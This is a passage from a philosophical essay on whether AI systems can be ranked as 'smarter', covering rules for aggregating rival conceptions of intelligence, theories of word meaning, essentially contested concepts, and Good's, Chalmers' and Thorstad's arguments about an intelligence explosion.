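Anna Khmelnitskaya proved an impossibility theorem for this case too. It applies when the dimensions fall into two or more groups and we can't compare amounts between groups. Its conditions resemble Arrow's but allow a rule to use all the information each scale provides. They also require that a tiny change in scores never make a drastic difference to the ranking. Under these conditions, any rule that gives a full ranking makes it depend on one group alone. The other groups can't even break ties, so it is hard to see how they are dimensions of the concept at all.

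Hedden and Nebel trace the problem to the use of bare numbers. If one person's figures for the sizes of some boxes are double another's, the two may be using different units, or they may disagree about how big the boxes are. Changing the units shouldn't affect the ranking, but changing the sizes might. Khmelnitskaya's theorem requires the ranking to stay the same in both cases, because the numbers are the same in both. Hedden and Nebel replace the numbers with the quantities themselves, such as 5 kilograms instead of 5. The requirement then loses most of its appeal, and without it many rules satisfy the remaining conditions.

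For "smarter", such a rule could give one point for each standard deviation on the general factor in a named sample of models, and one point for each halving of the actions needed to learn a named set of games. Hedden and Nebel give an abstract rule of this kind to show that one is possible, but they don't recommend it for any concept, and they doubt that one method suits all concepts. Their argument removes an obstacle to combining conceptions of intelligence, but it doesn't justify treating a standard deviation as worth one halving rather than three. A company could set the rate by how much it would pay for each, but another company would set a different rate.

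### Whether AI systems have uneven enough abilities

Arrow's theorem also requires the rule to handle every logically possible combination of scores. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest that a rule for "intelligent" may not need to do this, because a person is unlikely to have extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning. A rule that fails only for such people might be good enough.

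It is unclear whether we can say the same of AI systems. Their benchmark scores correlate even more strongly than people's test scores do, which suggests that extreme mismatches are rare. But *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of benchmarks for AI agents, reports that one component explained 67.1% of the variance between systems across whole benchmarks and only 32.0% across individual tasks. Some of that drop is expected, because averaging over many tasks removes noise. Mismatches are clearer when AI is compared with people, since the best models beat human experts at recalling science but do much less well at visual puzzles.

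These correlations are between tests, and the conceptions could still rank models differently when the test scores correlate. Even two tests of skill efficiency ranked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in opposite orders in July 2026. Majority comparison can also produce a circle when the scores are close. The example would give the same circle if its scores of 9, 6 and 3 were 6.1, 6.0 and 5.9, so ruling out very uneven systems would not be enough to prevent circles.

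A more useful restriction is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if we can arrange the models in a line so that each conception ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. A line from small, fast models to large, accurate ones might work, with a speed metric ranking models highest at one end and an accuracy metric at the other. When rankings are single-peaked and the number of conceptions is odd, majority comparison never produces a cycle. The rankings in the example aren't single-peaked because A, B and C each come last on one conception, so whichever of them we put between the other two, some conception ranks it below both.

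Gordienko and colleagues checked how often real rankings have this structure. They treated metrics such as accuracy and speed as voters, using published results for 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test. They searched sets of three metrics and found circular rankings in 51 of the 57 subjects. In formal logic, for instance, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

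A search of this kind shows that circles are easy to find, but not that they are common. The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 (41%) of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. Majority comparison gave a transitive order in about 94% of individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

The result depended heavily on which metrics were combined. With three versions of accuracy, majority comparison was always transitive and almost every case was single-peaked. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, only 40% of cases were single-peaked, although 81% still gave a transitive order.

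Speed and brevity aren't conceptions of intelligence, so we can't infer from these figures how often the four conceptions would produce a circle. The figures do suggest that the frequency depends on how much the conceptions overlap. Psychometric and task-capability rankings often come from the same benchmark scores, so they may agree about as well as two versions of accuracy do. Skill efficiency is more likely to disagree with both. A vote among the four conceptions could also tie two to two, since the guarantee covers only odd numbers of voters.

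Even when there is no full ranking, one model may still beat each of the others. In a separate collection of 80 datasets, Gordienko and colleagues found a transitive majority order on 40. On another 21, a single model beat every other model, despite cycles among the rest. Such a winner would be enough to support a claim that one model is the smartest, but not to rank all the models.

Restricting the possible scores may be a "Pyrrhic victory", according to Hedden and Nebel. Even if we knew exactly how every system scored, so that only one set of scores was possible, versions of the impossibility theorems would return if the systems were varied enough and the overall ranking depended only on their scores. A handful of leading models is not that varied, but the range of combinations of scores will be much wider if "smarter" is also meant to cover systems nobody has built yet.

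### The cost of diversity

A combined ranking seems most valuable when the things it combines are different, but *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) found that it is also least stable then. The paper treats tasks as voters and measures diversity by how much the tasks disagree about the ranking of models.

For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt tested stability by imagining that some of a task's answer key had been replaced with random answers. This pulls every model's score on the task toward chance, which gives the task less weight in the average but doesn't change which model is better at it. They then searched for the mixture of such changes that would disturb the overall ranking most. Across seven benchmarks, plus three that they constructed for comparison, the correlation between diversity and instability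 was 0.96 or 0.77, depending on how they measured the disturbance.

For eleven benchmarks that use only rankings, they added weaker models and checked whether the order of the top fifth changed. The correlation was lower, at 0.61 or 0.50, perhaps partly because they had to estimate missing scores.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worst set of changes reversed 54% of all pairs of models. For SuperGLUE, whose tasks are more alike, the figures were 0.13 and 12%. The percentages are worst cases found by a search, so an ordinary update to a benchmark would probably reverse fewer pairs.

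If conceptions behave like tasks, combining them will work best when they mostly agree, but then it hardly matters which one we use. When they disagree, small changes in weights or scales are more likely to determine which system ranks higher.

### Letting infinitely many environments vote

Arrow's theorem applies only when the number of voters is finite. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) avoids it by letting infinitely many environments vote on which of two agents is more intelligent. Agents earn rewards as in Legg and Hutter's measure, but each environment votes for the agent that earns more, regardless of the margin.

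Since we can't count a majority of infinitely many votes in the usual way, the rule needs a list of the sets of environments that are enough to win. Alexander requires the list to have four properties:

1. The empty set doesn't win.
2. Adding environments to a winning set produces another winning set.
3. The environments that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.
4. For every set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others wins.

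Mathematicians call such a list an ultrafilter. The third property prevents circles. If A beats B in one winning set of environments and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment the two sets share, and those shared environments also form a winning set. Majorities lack this property. In the example with three conceptions, A beats B on the psychometric conception and skill efficiency, and B beats C on the psychometric conception and task capability. The two majorities share only the psychometric conception, and one conception out of three isn't a majority.

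With finitely many environments, the same property leads to a dictator. We can keep taking the overlap of winning sets until we reach the smallest one, and the fourth property ensures that it contains a single environment. The agent that does better in that environment always wins. This would be a bad test of intelligence, because an agent that ignores everything it observes can match any other agent's score there by repeating that agent's actions. With infinitely many environments, there need not be a smallest winning set, so some ultrafilters have no dictator.

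Mathematicians have proved that a suitable list exists, but also that it is impossible to give an example of one. If the environments are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, A might do better in all the odd ones and B in all the even ones. The fourth property requires that either the odd environments or the even ones decide the comparison, but nothing determines which. The list also has to settle every other way of dividing the environments, and all these choices must be consistent with each other. Different lists can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Alexander accepts that these comparisons are useless for concrete calculations, but values them because they allow proofs about intelligence in general.

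One of those proofs shows how much the method leaves out. An agent that can tell from its first observation whether its environment is odd-numbered or even-numbered could copy A in the odd ones and B in the even ones. If A is excellent in the odd ones and hopeless in the even ones, and B is the reverse, the new agent is excellent everywhere. Yet the method must rank it exactly level with one of the two, because only one half of the environments decides the result.

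This proposal also can't combine the four conceptions, because it works only when there are infinitely many things to combine. It can be used to rank systems by generality without Legg and Hutter's weights, but nobody can look up the resulting ranking.

### Dimensions of intelligence or rival theories

All these methods treat the conceptions as dimensions of intelligence, just as the condition of the heart and the condition of the joints are dimensions of health. But Chollet thinks intelligence consists entirely in efficient learning, so his conception looks more like a rival theory of the whole than an account of one part.

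The difference affects what we can conclude from an average. Suppose a fifth system, E, scores 8 on all three conceptions in the example. It comes second on each, behind A, B or C, but first on an average with equal weights. If the conceptions are dimensions, this result is sensible, because E is excellent all round. If they are rival theories and one of them is correct, the average puts the wrong system first, whichever theory that is, because E comes second on all three.

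Averaging rival theories can still be a reasonable response to uncertainty. In one of Hedden and Nebel's examples of concepts with several dimensions, a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct may judge an action by how it ranks on each theory they take seriously. Similarly, someone unsure which conception of intelligence is correct could weight each by their confidence in it. E might then be the best system to choose, since it is nearly the smartest on every conception. But calling E the best choice under this uncertainty is different from calling it the smartest system.

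Philosophers also have a way to handle uncertainty without averaging, called My Favorite Theory. A person follows the moral theory they find most credible and consults the next one only when two actions tie under the first. If AI systems were compared this way, one conception of intelligence would again decide almost every case.

Weighting by confidence also assumes that one conception is correct. Someone who agrees with Carnap that no explication is strictly right or wrong has no correct conception to be uncertain about, and would need another reason for the weights.

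A supporter of combining the conceptions can reply that doing tasks well, learning quickly and coping with many environments could all be parts of intelligence, even if Chollet and others each treated one part as the whole. This fits everyday usage fairly well. But the result would be a fifth conception, and its supporters would have to defend its list of parts and the weight given to each. They would also have to avoid counting the same benchmark results twice, under both the psychometric and task-capability conceptions, because researchers calculate general factor scores from task scores.

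### When every admissible rule agrees

We may not need to choose one aggregation rule. D'Ambrosio and Hedden propose that the context of a conversation excludes some rules and leaves others admissible. A comparison is determinately true if it is true under every admissible rule and determinately false if it is false under every one. Otherwise it is neither.

In the original example, "A is smarter than D" is determinately true because every rule that satisfies weak Pareto ranks A above D. "A is smarter than B" is neither determinately true nor determinately false if both sets of weights are admissible. But people don't have to agree on exact weights to settle the comparison. A ranks above B whenever task capability has a weight below a third, so if everyone in a conversation about unfamiliar work would give it a weight of at most 0.3, A is determinately smarter than B.

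The more rules we admit for combining the conceptions, the fewer comparisons are determinately true. If any weights are admissible, including putting all the weight on one conception, a system is determinately smarter only when it leads on every conception. If we include the generality conception, we must exclude contrived reference machines, because for almost any comparison, some such machine would reverse it.

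On this account, "smarter" is vague if several rules are admissible, and incomplete if a rule leaves some systems unranked. If only weighted sums are admissible, each one ranks A, B or C first, possibly in a tie. It is then determinately true that one of the three is at least as smart as both of the others, though it is not determinate which one. If the Strong Pareto Rule is the only admissible rule, the same statement is false, because none of the three is at least as smart as either of the others. The framework that D'Ambrosio and Hedden propose allows both vagueness and incompleteness, and it leaves open whether one of the admissible rules is the correct one without our knowing it.

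Indeterminacy also differs from equality. If a developer improves A by 0.1 on every conception, the new version is determinately smarter than the old one, but whether it is smarter than B still depends on the weights. If the old version and B had been exactly equal, any improvement would have made the new version smarter than B.

If "smarter" is vague, "smartest" is vague too. Every admissible rule may rank some AI model at least as high as all the others, without any one model ranking above all the others under every rule. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as the most intelligent model in the world is determinately true only if every admissible rule ranks Astra above every other model.

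## What could make one conception the meaning of "smarter", and why none has been adopted

Ranking or combining the conceptions produces a proposal about what "smarter" should mean. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) distinguishes proposing a meaning for a disputed word, which the disputants may then decide to adopt, from discovering one that they can all accept. We might discover the meaning of "smarter" in how people already use the word, or in a hidden property it refers to. It is also possible that the meaning changes between conversations, or that the word refers to nothing and we should drop it.

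### What speakers already mean

If usage determines what "smarter" refers to, the word refers to whatever relation best fits the comparisons that competent speakers make. Most of those comparisons have been between people, and Wang (2022) explains in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* why they don't show which conception is right. People start life with roughly similar abilities, so someone who solves problems much better than others of the same age has usually learned faster too. Speakers could therefore use "smarter" for either a greater current ability to solve problems or a faster improvement in that ability, without noticing the difference.

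Among computers, the more skilled program may be the one that improves more slowly. Suppose one program never learns and always scores 80 on a set of problems, while another has risen from 20 to 60 in a month and is still improving. The first has the higher S(t) and the second has the higher S′(t). Past remarks about clever people don't settle which program is smarter, because hardly any of them were about a pair like this.

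Wang thinks S′(t) is closer to the intuitive meaning, partly because IQ was originally a child's mental age divided by the child's actual age. The original definition of IQ is weak evidence about usage, because modern tests report how a person compares with a population, and most people who call someone smart aren't thinking of a test.

Newer usage could still settle what "smarter" means. If nearly everyone who compared AI models called the one with higher task scores smarter, even when the other learned faster, the word would come to refer to task capability. A survey could test whether people use the word this way by describing pairs of systems whose ranking depends on the conception used and asking which system is smarter.

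### Agreement within a community

A community can also give a word a meaning by stipulating one. Astronomers did this for "planet" in 2006, when the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition that excluded Pluto. The vote changed textbooks because most astronomers accept the union's authority over such terms. No organization has similar authority over "smarter". ARC Prize can decide how to score its own tests, but it can't make a newspaper or a rival company use "smarter" for whichever system scores higher.

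A single contract or research paper can define "more intelligent" as "higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index", which gives every comparison in it a definite meaning. But that definition doesn't bind people who never accepted it, and it doesn't show what anyone meant by the term beforehand. When astronomers called Pluto a planet in 1950, they weren't using the definition adopted in 2006.

### A hidden property, as with "water"

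People talked about water long before anyone knew its chemistry. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *historical causal theories* summarizes how the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained this. Someone first applies a word to samples, and the word then refers to everything with the same internal structure as the samples. Other people who borrow the word refer to the same stuff, even if they know little about it. "Gold" therefore refers to the element with atomic number 79, even when the speaker has never heard of atoms.

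In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that its lakes contain a liquid with a different formula, XYZ for short, instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and a person on Earth could have had the same thoughts about "water" as their double on Twin Earth. Putnam argues that the word still referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because each speaker used it for whatever was the same liquid as the local samples. *Putnam's theory of natural kinds and their names is not the same* notes that Putnam later disagreed with Kripke and rejected the claim that water is necessarily H₂O. For "smarter", we need only the weaker idea that a word can refer to a property its users have yet to identify.

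"Warmer" is a closer parallel to "smarter" than "water" is, because both words compare things. People once judged warmth mostly by touch, and a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer. Physicists found a quantity, temperature, that explains how heat flows and why touch misleads us, so we now accept that the spoons are equally warm. If "smarter" works the same way, researchers might discover that a system everyone had thought smarter than another was not.

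They would have to find one property that explains success across tasks in both people and machines. It would need to meet these conditions:

- It comes in degrees, so that one system can have more of it than another.
- Systems with more of it do better at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, when their knowledge and resources are equal.
- Increasing it in a system improves performance on tasks that otherwise have little in common.
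- People and AI systems both have it.

The last condition matters because people were the original samples. If the property turned out to be something about nerve cells, AI systems would not have intelligence, just as XYZ is not water, and no AI system would be smarter than another. The property must therefore be abstract enough for a brain and a computer to share. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) bases its definition on analogy, the similarity among things that fall under one concept. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) bases its definition on how far a system generalizes instead of memorizing. Either could be right, but someone would still have to show that the quantity it defines explains why some people and machines succeed at more tasks than others.

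Evidence that abilities improve separately would count against intelligence being a single property. The "Claudiness" pattern, in which Anthropic's models became strong at agentic coding without becoming exceptional at mathematics, is slight evidence of this kind. So would evidence that systems with equal overall scores have quite different abilities. Serpico (2018), in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, makes this argument about people. Two people with the same low IQ may be weak at different things, and for different reasons, such as an inherited disorder in one and a head injury in the other. Serpico concludes that there is no need to treat intelligence as a natural kind.

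The difference in causes proves little, since temperature is one property whether the sun or a stove warms the room. The difference in abilities is more serious, because the equal scores may then not represent equal amounts of anything.

Serpico also considers a looser account, by the philosopher Richard Boyd, on which a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, so a tiger without stripes is still a tiger. Intelligence could be a kind in this sense even if no one ability were essential to it. But this account would help more with "intelligent" than with "smarter", because if A has more of some properties in the cluster and B has more of others, we again need an aggregation rule to rank them.

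Putnam's theory allows that there may be nothing to discover. Someone who points at a glass of gin by mistake and says "this is water" has not made "water" a word for gin. Defining a word by pointing at a sample presupposes that the sample is the same liquid as most of what people call water, and if it isn't, the meaning depends on what Putnam calls "fallback" conditions. If the people and machines we call smart have no single property in common, "smarter" might fall back on something observable, such as performance. It might also cover more than one property, as "jade" covers two different minerals.

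Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he could still refer to elms by relying on people who knew the difference. Relying on experts also works for gold, because they agree on how to identify it. Chen points out that intelligence, unlike gold, is invisible, and that researchers still debate how it shows itself in the physical world. Until they agree or find a common property, a journalist who relies on them when calling a model smarter takes on their uncertainty.

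### Meaning that depends on context

Perhaps "smarter" means different things in different conversations. Engineers choosing a coding assistant might mean better performance on software tasks, while engineers planning a robot for an unfamiliar environment might mean faster learning. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) finds a strong form of contextualism and pluralism about what intelligence means in two accounts that challenge the idea of AGI and in a third that rethinks AGI by looking at natural intelligence. This view is attractive partly because it explains how people can use the word successfully without agreeing on a definition.

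In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. They argue that it belongs to an "agent-in-context", the agent together with the context in which it acts, and not to the agent alone.

Barack and Jaegle's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and has to walk from a Manhattan hotel to a museum. Otto gets there slowly, because even random turns on the regular street grid eventually lead to the museum. With a notebook of directions, someone in Otto's condition gets there more often and faster. But someone with the same disease who has lost a phone in the woods can't get back to the car. The ability to navigate varies with the surroundings, so Barack and Jaegle attribute it to the person together with the notebook or the streets.

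One objection is that carbon dioxide isn't part of a plant, even though the plant needs it to produce oxygen. Barack and Jaegle reply that we should exclude whatever an agent needs for every type of task, such as the oxygen Otto breathes, and include what a particular type requires. They admit that this won't settle every case. For an AI system, the rule would exclude electricity and include a program for mapping mazes. A general-purpose harness is harder to classify, because it helps with many types of task but isn't necessary for all of them.

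On this view, comparing intelligence requires a measure as well as a context. "Otto is more intelligent with the notebook than without it" is true if the measure is how often Otto arrives. Barack and Jaegle can accept that one AI model beats another on a set of tests under fixed conditions, but they regard this as a result about those tests, not about general intelligence. They call comparisons across different agents and contexts "ill-posed".

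To illustrate this, they imagine Fred, a master toolmaker in the Stone Age, and George, who half-attentively pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools and would do better on any modern test, but Fred excelled at one of the hardest crafts of his time. Raising both in George's world would not settle who was smarter, because Fred succeeded partly through deference to authority during a long apprenticeship and through fine control of his hands, and neither might be much use there.

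The argument is less convincing for AI models than for Fred and George. Nobody can raise Fred again in a different context, but researchers can run copies of two models in as many contexts as they like. If one model does better in all of them, we can naturally conclude that it is smarter over that range of contexts. If the results are mixed, ranking the models overall requires weighting the contexts, as Barack and Jaegle say, but the models can still be compared in each context.

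Barack and Jaegle say their claim is about which systems have intelligence, not about what the word "intelligence" means. But anyone who accepts their claim has to treat "A is smarter than B" as shorthand for a longer statement that specifies the contexts and the measure. The drawback, as with any contextual account, is that two speakers who seem to disagree may not be disagreeing. Suppose one person calls GPT-6 Astra smarter than Claude Fable 5.1 because it led on the whole Epoch index, and another says the reverse because Fable 5.1 led on the software engineering benchmarks. If each has a different measure in mind, both are right, just as "it's raining" can be true in London while "it isn't raining" is true in Madrid. Yet they would probably think they were contradicting each other.

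A defender can answer that they do disagree, but about which measure deserves the word or which model to buy. This describes some arguments about AI well, but it fits less well when a claim is repeated outside its original context. A reader who sees a company's claim in a headline will supply their own context, and may come to believe something the company never said.

### Wang on systems with different aims

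Wang concludes, more narrowly, that strictly speaking, it makes no sense to ask which of two AI projects with different conceptions of intelligence has produced the "more intelligent" system. Some projects try to imitate the brain, some to pass for human in conversation, some to solve hard problems, and others to follow a general principle of rationality. We can still compare their systems' skill at a specific application.

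Systems that share a working definition of intelligence can be compared. For example, a new version of Wang's reasoning system NARS is more intelligent than the previous one, other things being equal, if it can express more, make more kinds of inference or use computing time more efficiently. This gives only a partial order, since one version may do better than another in some environments and worse in others. Wang suggests that a system could also have an "IQ" equal to the percentage of comparable systems it beats, which would change as new systems appeared.

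Different aims don't obviously prevent a comparison. A delivery van and a racing bicycle serve different purposes, but one can still be faster than the other because the meaning of "faster" doesn't depend on what the designers wanted. Wang's conclusion follows only if "more intelligent" has no such independent meaning, which is what we are trying to find out. The conclusion also has little bearing on the comparisons people argue about most, which are between leading language models whose makers use similar methods and compete for the same customers.

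### Dropping the word

Another response is to stop looking for a referent for "smarter" and talk about specific abilities instead. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes a researcher, evidently the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who defined "educability" explicitly and remarked that intelligence has no such definition. Some philosophers have similarly proposed that psychology should drop "emotion" and "concept" because neither names a natural kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses reasons to doubt that there is a reference relation at all, but these would apply to "water" as much as to "smarter".

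An everyday word can be worth keeping even if it doesn't name a natural kind. Gardeners find "weed" useful, though it doesn't name a botanical kind. "Smarter" is similarly useful when one system is better at everything that anyone in the conversation cares about. The case for dropping it is stronger when two models have mixed records, because a specific claim such as "solves more software problems at the same price" is more informative.

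But specific abilities can raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. "Better at mathematics" covers arithmetic, geometry and proof, and one model may be better at some of these and another model at others. Replacing "smarter" with narrower terms makes disagreements smaller and easier to check, but evaluators still have to choose tasks and decide how much each one counts.

### Many nominations, no shared adoption

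There are many candidates for the meaning of "smarter". Legg and Hutter proposed success across all environments, and Chollet proposed efficiency in acquiring skills. Chen offers the Extended Predictive Hypothesis specifically for comparing AI agents with one another and with people, and hopes that the long debate about their intelligence "can finally come to an end". *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) proposes five architectural conditions for what it calls True Intelligence, but concedes that the label is "a flag planted in contested territory".

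The people who make comparative claims have not adopted any one conception. Adoption would require companies to apply a conception even when their own model lost, and rivals, journalists and customers to accept the result. Chollet's conception has perhaps come closest, since companies discuss their results on the ARC-AGI tests. But *On a measure of intelligence* credits the definition with causing debate and influencing evaluation, which is less than general acceptance. A company can also use the tests without accepting the definition. Alongside its claim for Astra, for example, OpenAI listed records on tests of software engineering and computer use, which measure skill.

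### Purposes, easy cases and short-lived tests

One explanation for the lack of agreement is that people want different things from a definition. Their stated purposes do differ; Wang, for example, wants to guide research, while Aguilera Briones wants to settle public disputes. But it is conjecture that this prevents agreement, since cooks and physicists also have different purposes and still share a concept of temperature. Different purposes probably matter more for "smarter" because nobody has found a single quantity that serves them all.

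Another explanation is that most comparisons have been too easy to require choosing a conception. GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, so readers could agree that it was smarter without agreeing on how to weight the abilities. The strong correlations between benchmarks suggest that such cases are common when one model is much stronger than the other. But if easy cases were the whole explanation, people should have moved toward a shared conception as the leading models became closer in ability. Companies still claim first place without one, so the explanation is more plausible for the past than for the present.

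Leading models also saturate AI tests quickly. They saturated ARC-AGI-3, for example, within eight months of its release. It would have been hard to agree on what "warmer" meant if every thermometer had reached the top of its scale within a year and its replacement had measured something slightly different. The saturation is well documented, but its effect on the meaning of "smarter" is an inference. Saturation can't fully explain why no conception has been adopted, because the Epoch index was designed to outlast individual benchmarks and has not become the agreed meaning either. A conception can also survive the saturation of a test, as Chollet's did when ARC-AGI-3 replaced the earlier puzzles.

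### A word of praise

Calling a system "smarter" praises it as well as describing it. *Making Intelligence* (2022) classifies intelligence as a thick concept, one that combines description with evaluation, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) traces disputes over how to define intelligence to this combination. If this is right, choosing a definition partly means deciding which abilities deserve admiration, and measurements alone can't settle that.

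Gallie gives the best-known account of how such disputes can continue without anyone being confused. He imagines a championship with no points or judges, in a game something like skittles. One team relies on fast bowling, and others concentrate on direction or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. Everyone can agree about how each team bowls and still disagree about who the champions are.

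Gallie calls a concept essentially contested if it meets five conditions, and "smarter" seems to meet them fairly well:

- It credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
- The achievement has several parts, such as solving problems and learning quickly.
- People can reasonably rank the importance of these parts in different ways.
- The achievement can take new forms that nobody could have predicted, as it has with AI.
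- Each side knows that others contest its use of the word and defends that use against theirs.

Gallie considers the objection that the teams might be playing different games. He answers that they are competing for the same championship if each developed its style by imitating an exemplar, an earlier team or tradition that they all accept as showing how to play. For intelligence, the obvious exemplar is the human mind. That choice suits Chen, who wants "more intelligent" to mean the same for people and AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who start from a theory of human abilities. It suits Legg and Hutter less well, because they wanted a measure free of human bias. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the people in the dispute share an exemplar.

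In an experiment, researchers could give people who disagree about which model is smarter two separate terms, "more capable" and "quicker to learn". If they stopped arguing, their dispute was probably a confusion of two concepts, like the one Carnap found in debates about probability. If they accepted both terms but still argued about which one was real intelligence, Gallie's account would be more plausible. Without such evidence, the claim that "smarter" is essentially contested is conjecture, though it is hard to deny that the word is a term of praise.

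An institution can officially define a word even if the word expresses praise. *Making Intelligence* gives health as another thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates, and the World Health Organization has defined health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. The praise in "intelligent" therefore better explains why people care who defines intelligence than why no institution has defined it.

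### Commercial interest in vagueness

Companies may also benefit from leaving "smarter" undefined, because they can then emphasize coding after one release and learning speed after the next, depending on where their models lead. Aguilera Briones observes that leading developers' definitions of AGI have different commercial and regulatory implications, and that the head of OpenAI has questioned whether the term is useful while the company raises money on the promise of AGI.

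This is evidence that companies have an interest in the choice of definition, but not that they keep the word vague on purpose. Aguilera Briones also declines to infer a motive from a benefit. Better evidence of intent would be internal discussions of how to word announcements, or a pattern of companies dropping a measure as soon as they stopped leading on it. A company that expected to keep leading on one measure would instead gain if everyone adopted it. Commercial interest also can't explain why academics with nothing to sell have failed to agree on a definition.

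## Which conception particular arguments about smarter AI need

We can assess an argument about smarter AI before people agree on what "smarter" means, by checking whether a single meaning makes all the premises true. If the premises are true only when the word changes meaning between them, the argument equivocates, as does the argument that rivers have banks and banks lend money, so rivers have something that lends money.

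### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In numbered steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
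4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

Steps 1 to 3 work without any measure of general intelligence, because a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity must surpass them in design, which is one of those activities.

The meaning of "better" can shift at step 4, where it has to be "better at designing machines". If the machine designed a successor that was better at chemistry but worse at design, the process could stop there. Good's definition doesn't rule this out, because it compares machines with people and not with one another.

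### Chalmers' proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills this gap with an explicit premise. He calls a system AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The step from AI+ to AI++ is, in simplified form:

1. People will create a system more intelligent than themselves.
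2. An increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.
3. So each system can create a successor that is more intelligent by at least the same proportion.
4. Enough of these steps lead to AI++.

Chalmers calls premise 2 the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never reaches 22%.

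These percentages require a ratio scale, and the choice of scale can make the thesis true or false. Suppose four successive systems score 100, 110, 121 and 133.1, so that each gain is 10%. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, they score about 2.000, 2.041, 2.083 and 2.124, and the gains shrink from 2.07% to 2.03% to 1.99%. Chalmers concedes that almost any measure on which the argument succeeds can be rescaled into one on which it fails, and asks for a measure that fits our intuitions about intelligence.

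Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls growth singular if it passes every finite level before some fixed date. An explosion of this kind remains singular under this rescaling, because the logarithm also passes every finite level before that date. Growth that is merely faster than exponential may not remain so. For example, a quantity that grows as e^(t²) has a logarithm that grows only as t².

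Singular growth is hard to achieve because, as Ord shows, the time each generation takes must shrink toward zero. It can also be less impressive than it sounds. If a system stops making mistakes at some task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its reliability has only reached 100%.

### A capacity that amplifies itself

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument for people who doubt that there is any such thing as general intelligence. It replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H:

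1. G is self-amplifying: we can create systems with more G than we have, and systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with G.
2. G is correlated with H, a capacity we care about, in such a way that a large enough increase in G guarantees any given level of H.
3. So, absent defeaters, both G and H will far exceed human levels.

Defeaters are whatever stops systems from using their capacity to create successors, such as a disaster or a decision not to build them.

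If human G is 1 and we can create a system with a G of 1.1, that system has 10% more G than we do. By premise 1, it can then create a system with at least 10% more G than the best we can create, which means a G of at least 1.21. The same reasoning gives at least 1.331 for the next system, and so on.

G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning ability. Under this version, we don't need to rank all systems by intelligence, and we can't equivocate between G and H because they have different names. The correlation between G and H is now a separate claim, which can be false, rather than an assumption hidden in the word "intelligence". Chalmers finds the correlation more plausible when H is the capacity to do science than when it is the capacity to be happy.

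The task-capability conception fits G better than the other three do, provided the tasks consist of AI research. A general factor score is relative to a sample of models and is often negative, so proportionate increases in it make no sense. Legg and Hutter's measure can't exceed 1, so a system that starts at 0.2 can become at most five times as intelligent. A system with high skill efficiency might quickly learn to do AI research but never do it very well.

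Correlations between benchmarks give some support to premise 2, since models good at coding also tend to be good at mathematics. But Chalmers warns that correlations among humans may not hold among artificial systems. Correlations among today's models may likewise fail among successors that an AI system designs only for AI research. The "Claudiness" pattern is a mild example of abilities failing to correlate. Chalmers answers that the correlation only has to hold within some type of system we could build. G can also lead to H indirectly, if systems with high G are good at creating other systems with high H.

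### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may approach the human level. He gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate.

- An extraordinary claim about growth requires extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. New drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.
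- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be eliminated and the rest can't, it becomes at most ten times faster.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics limit improvements in hardware.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing resources behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

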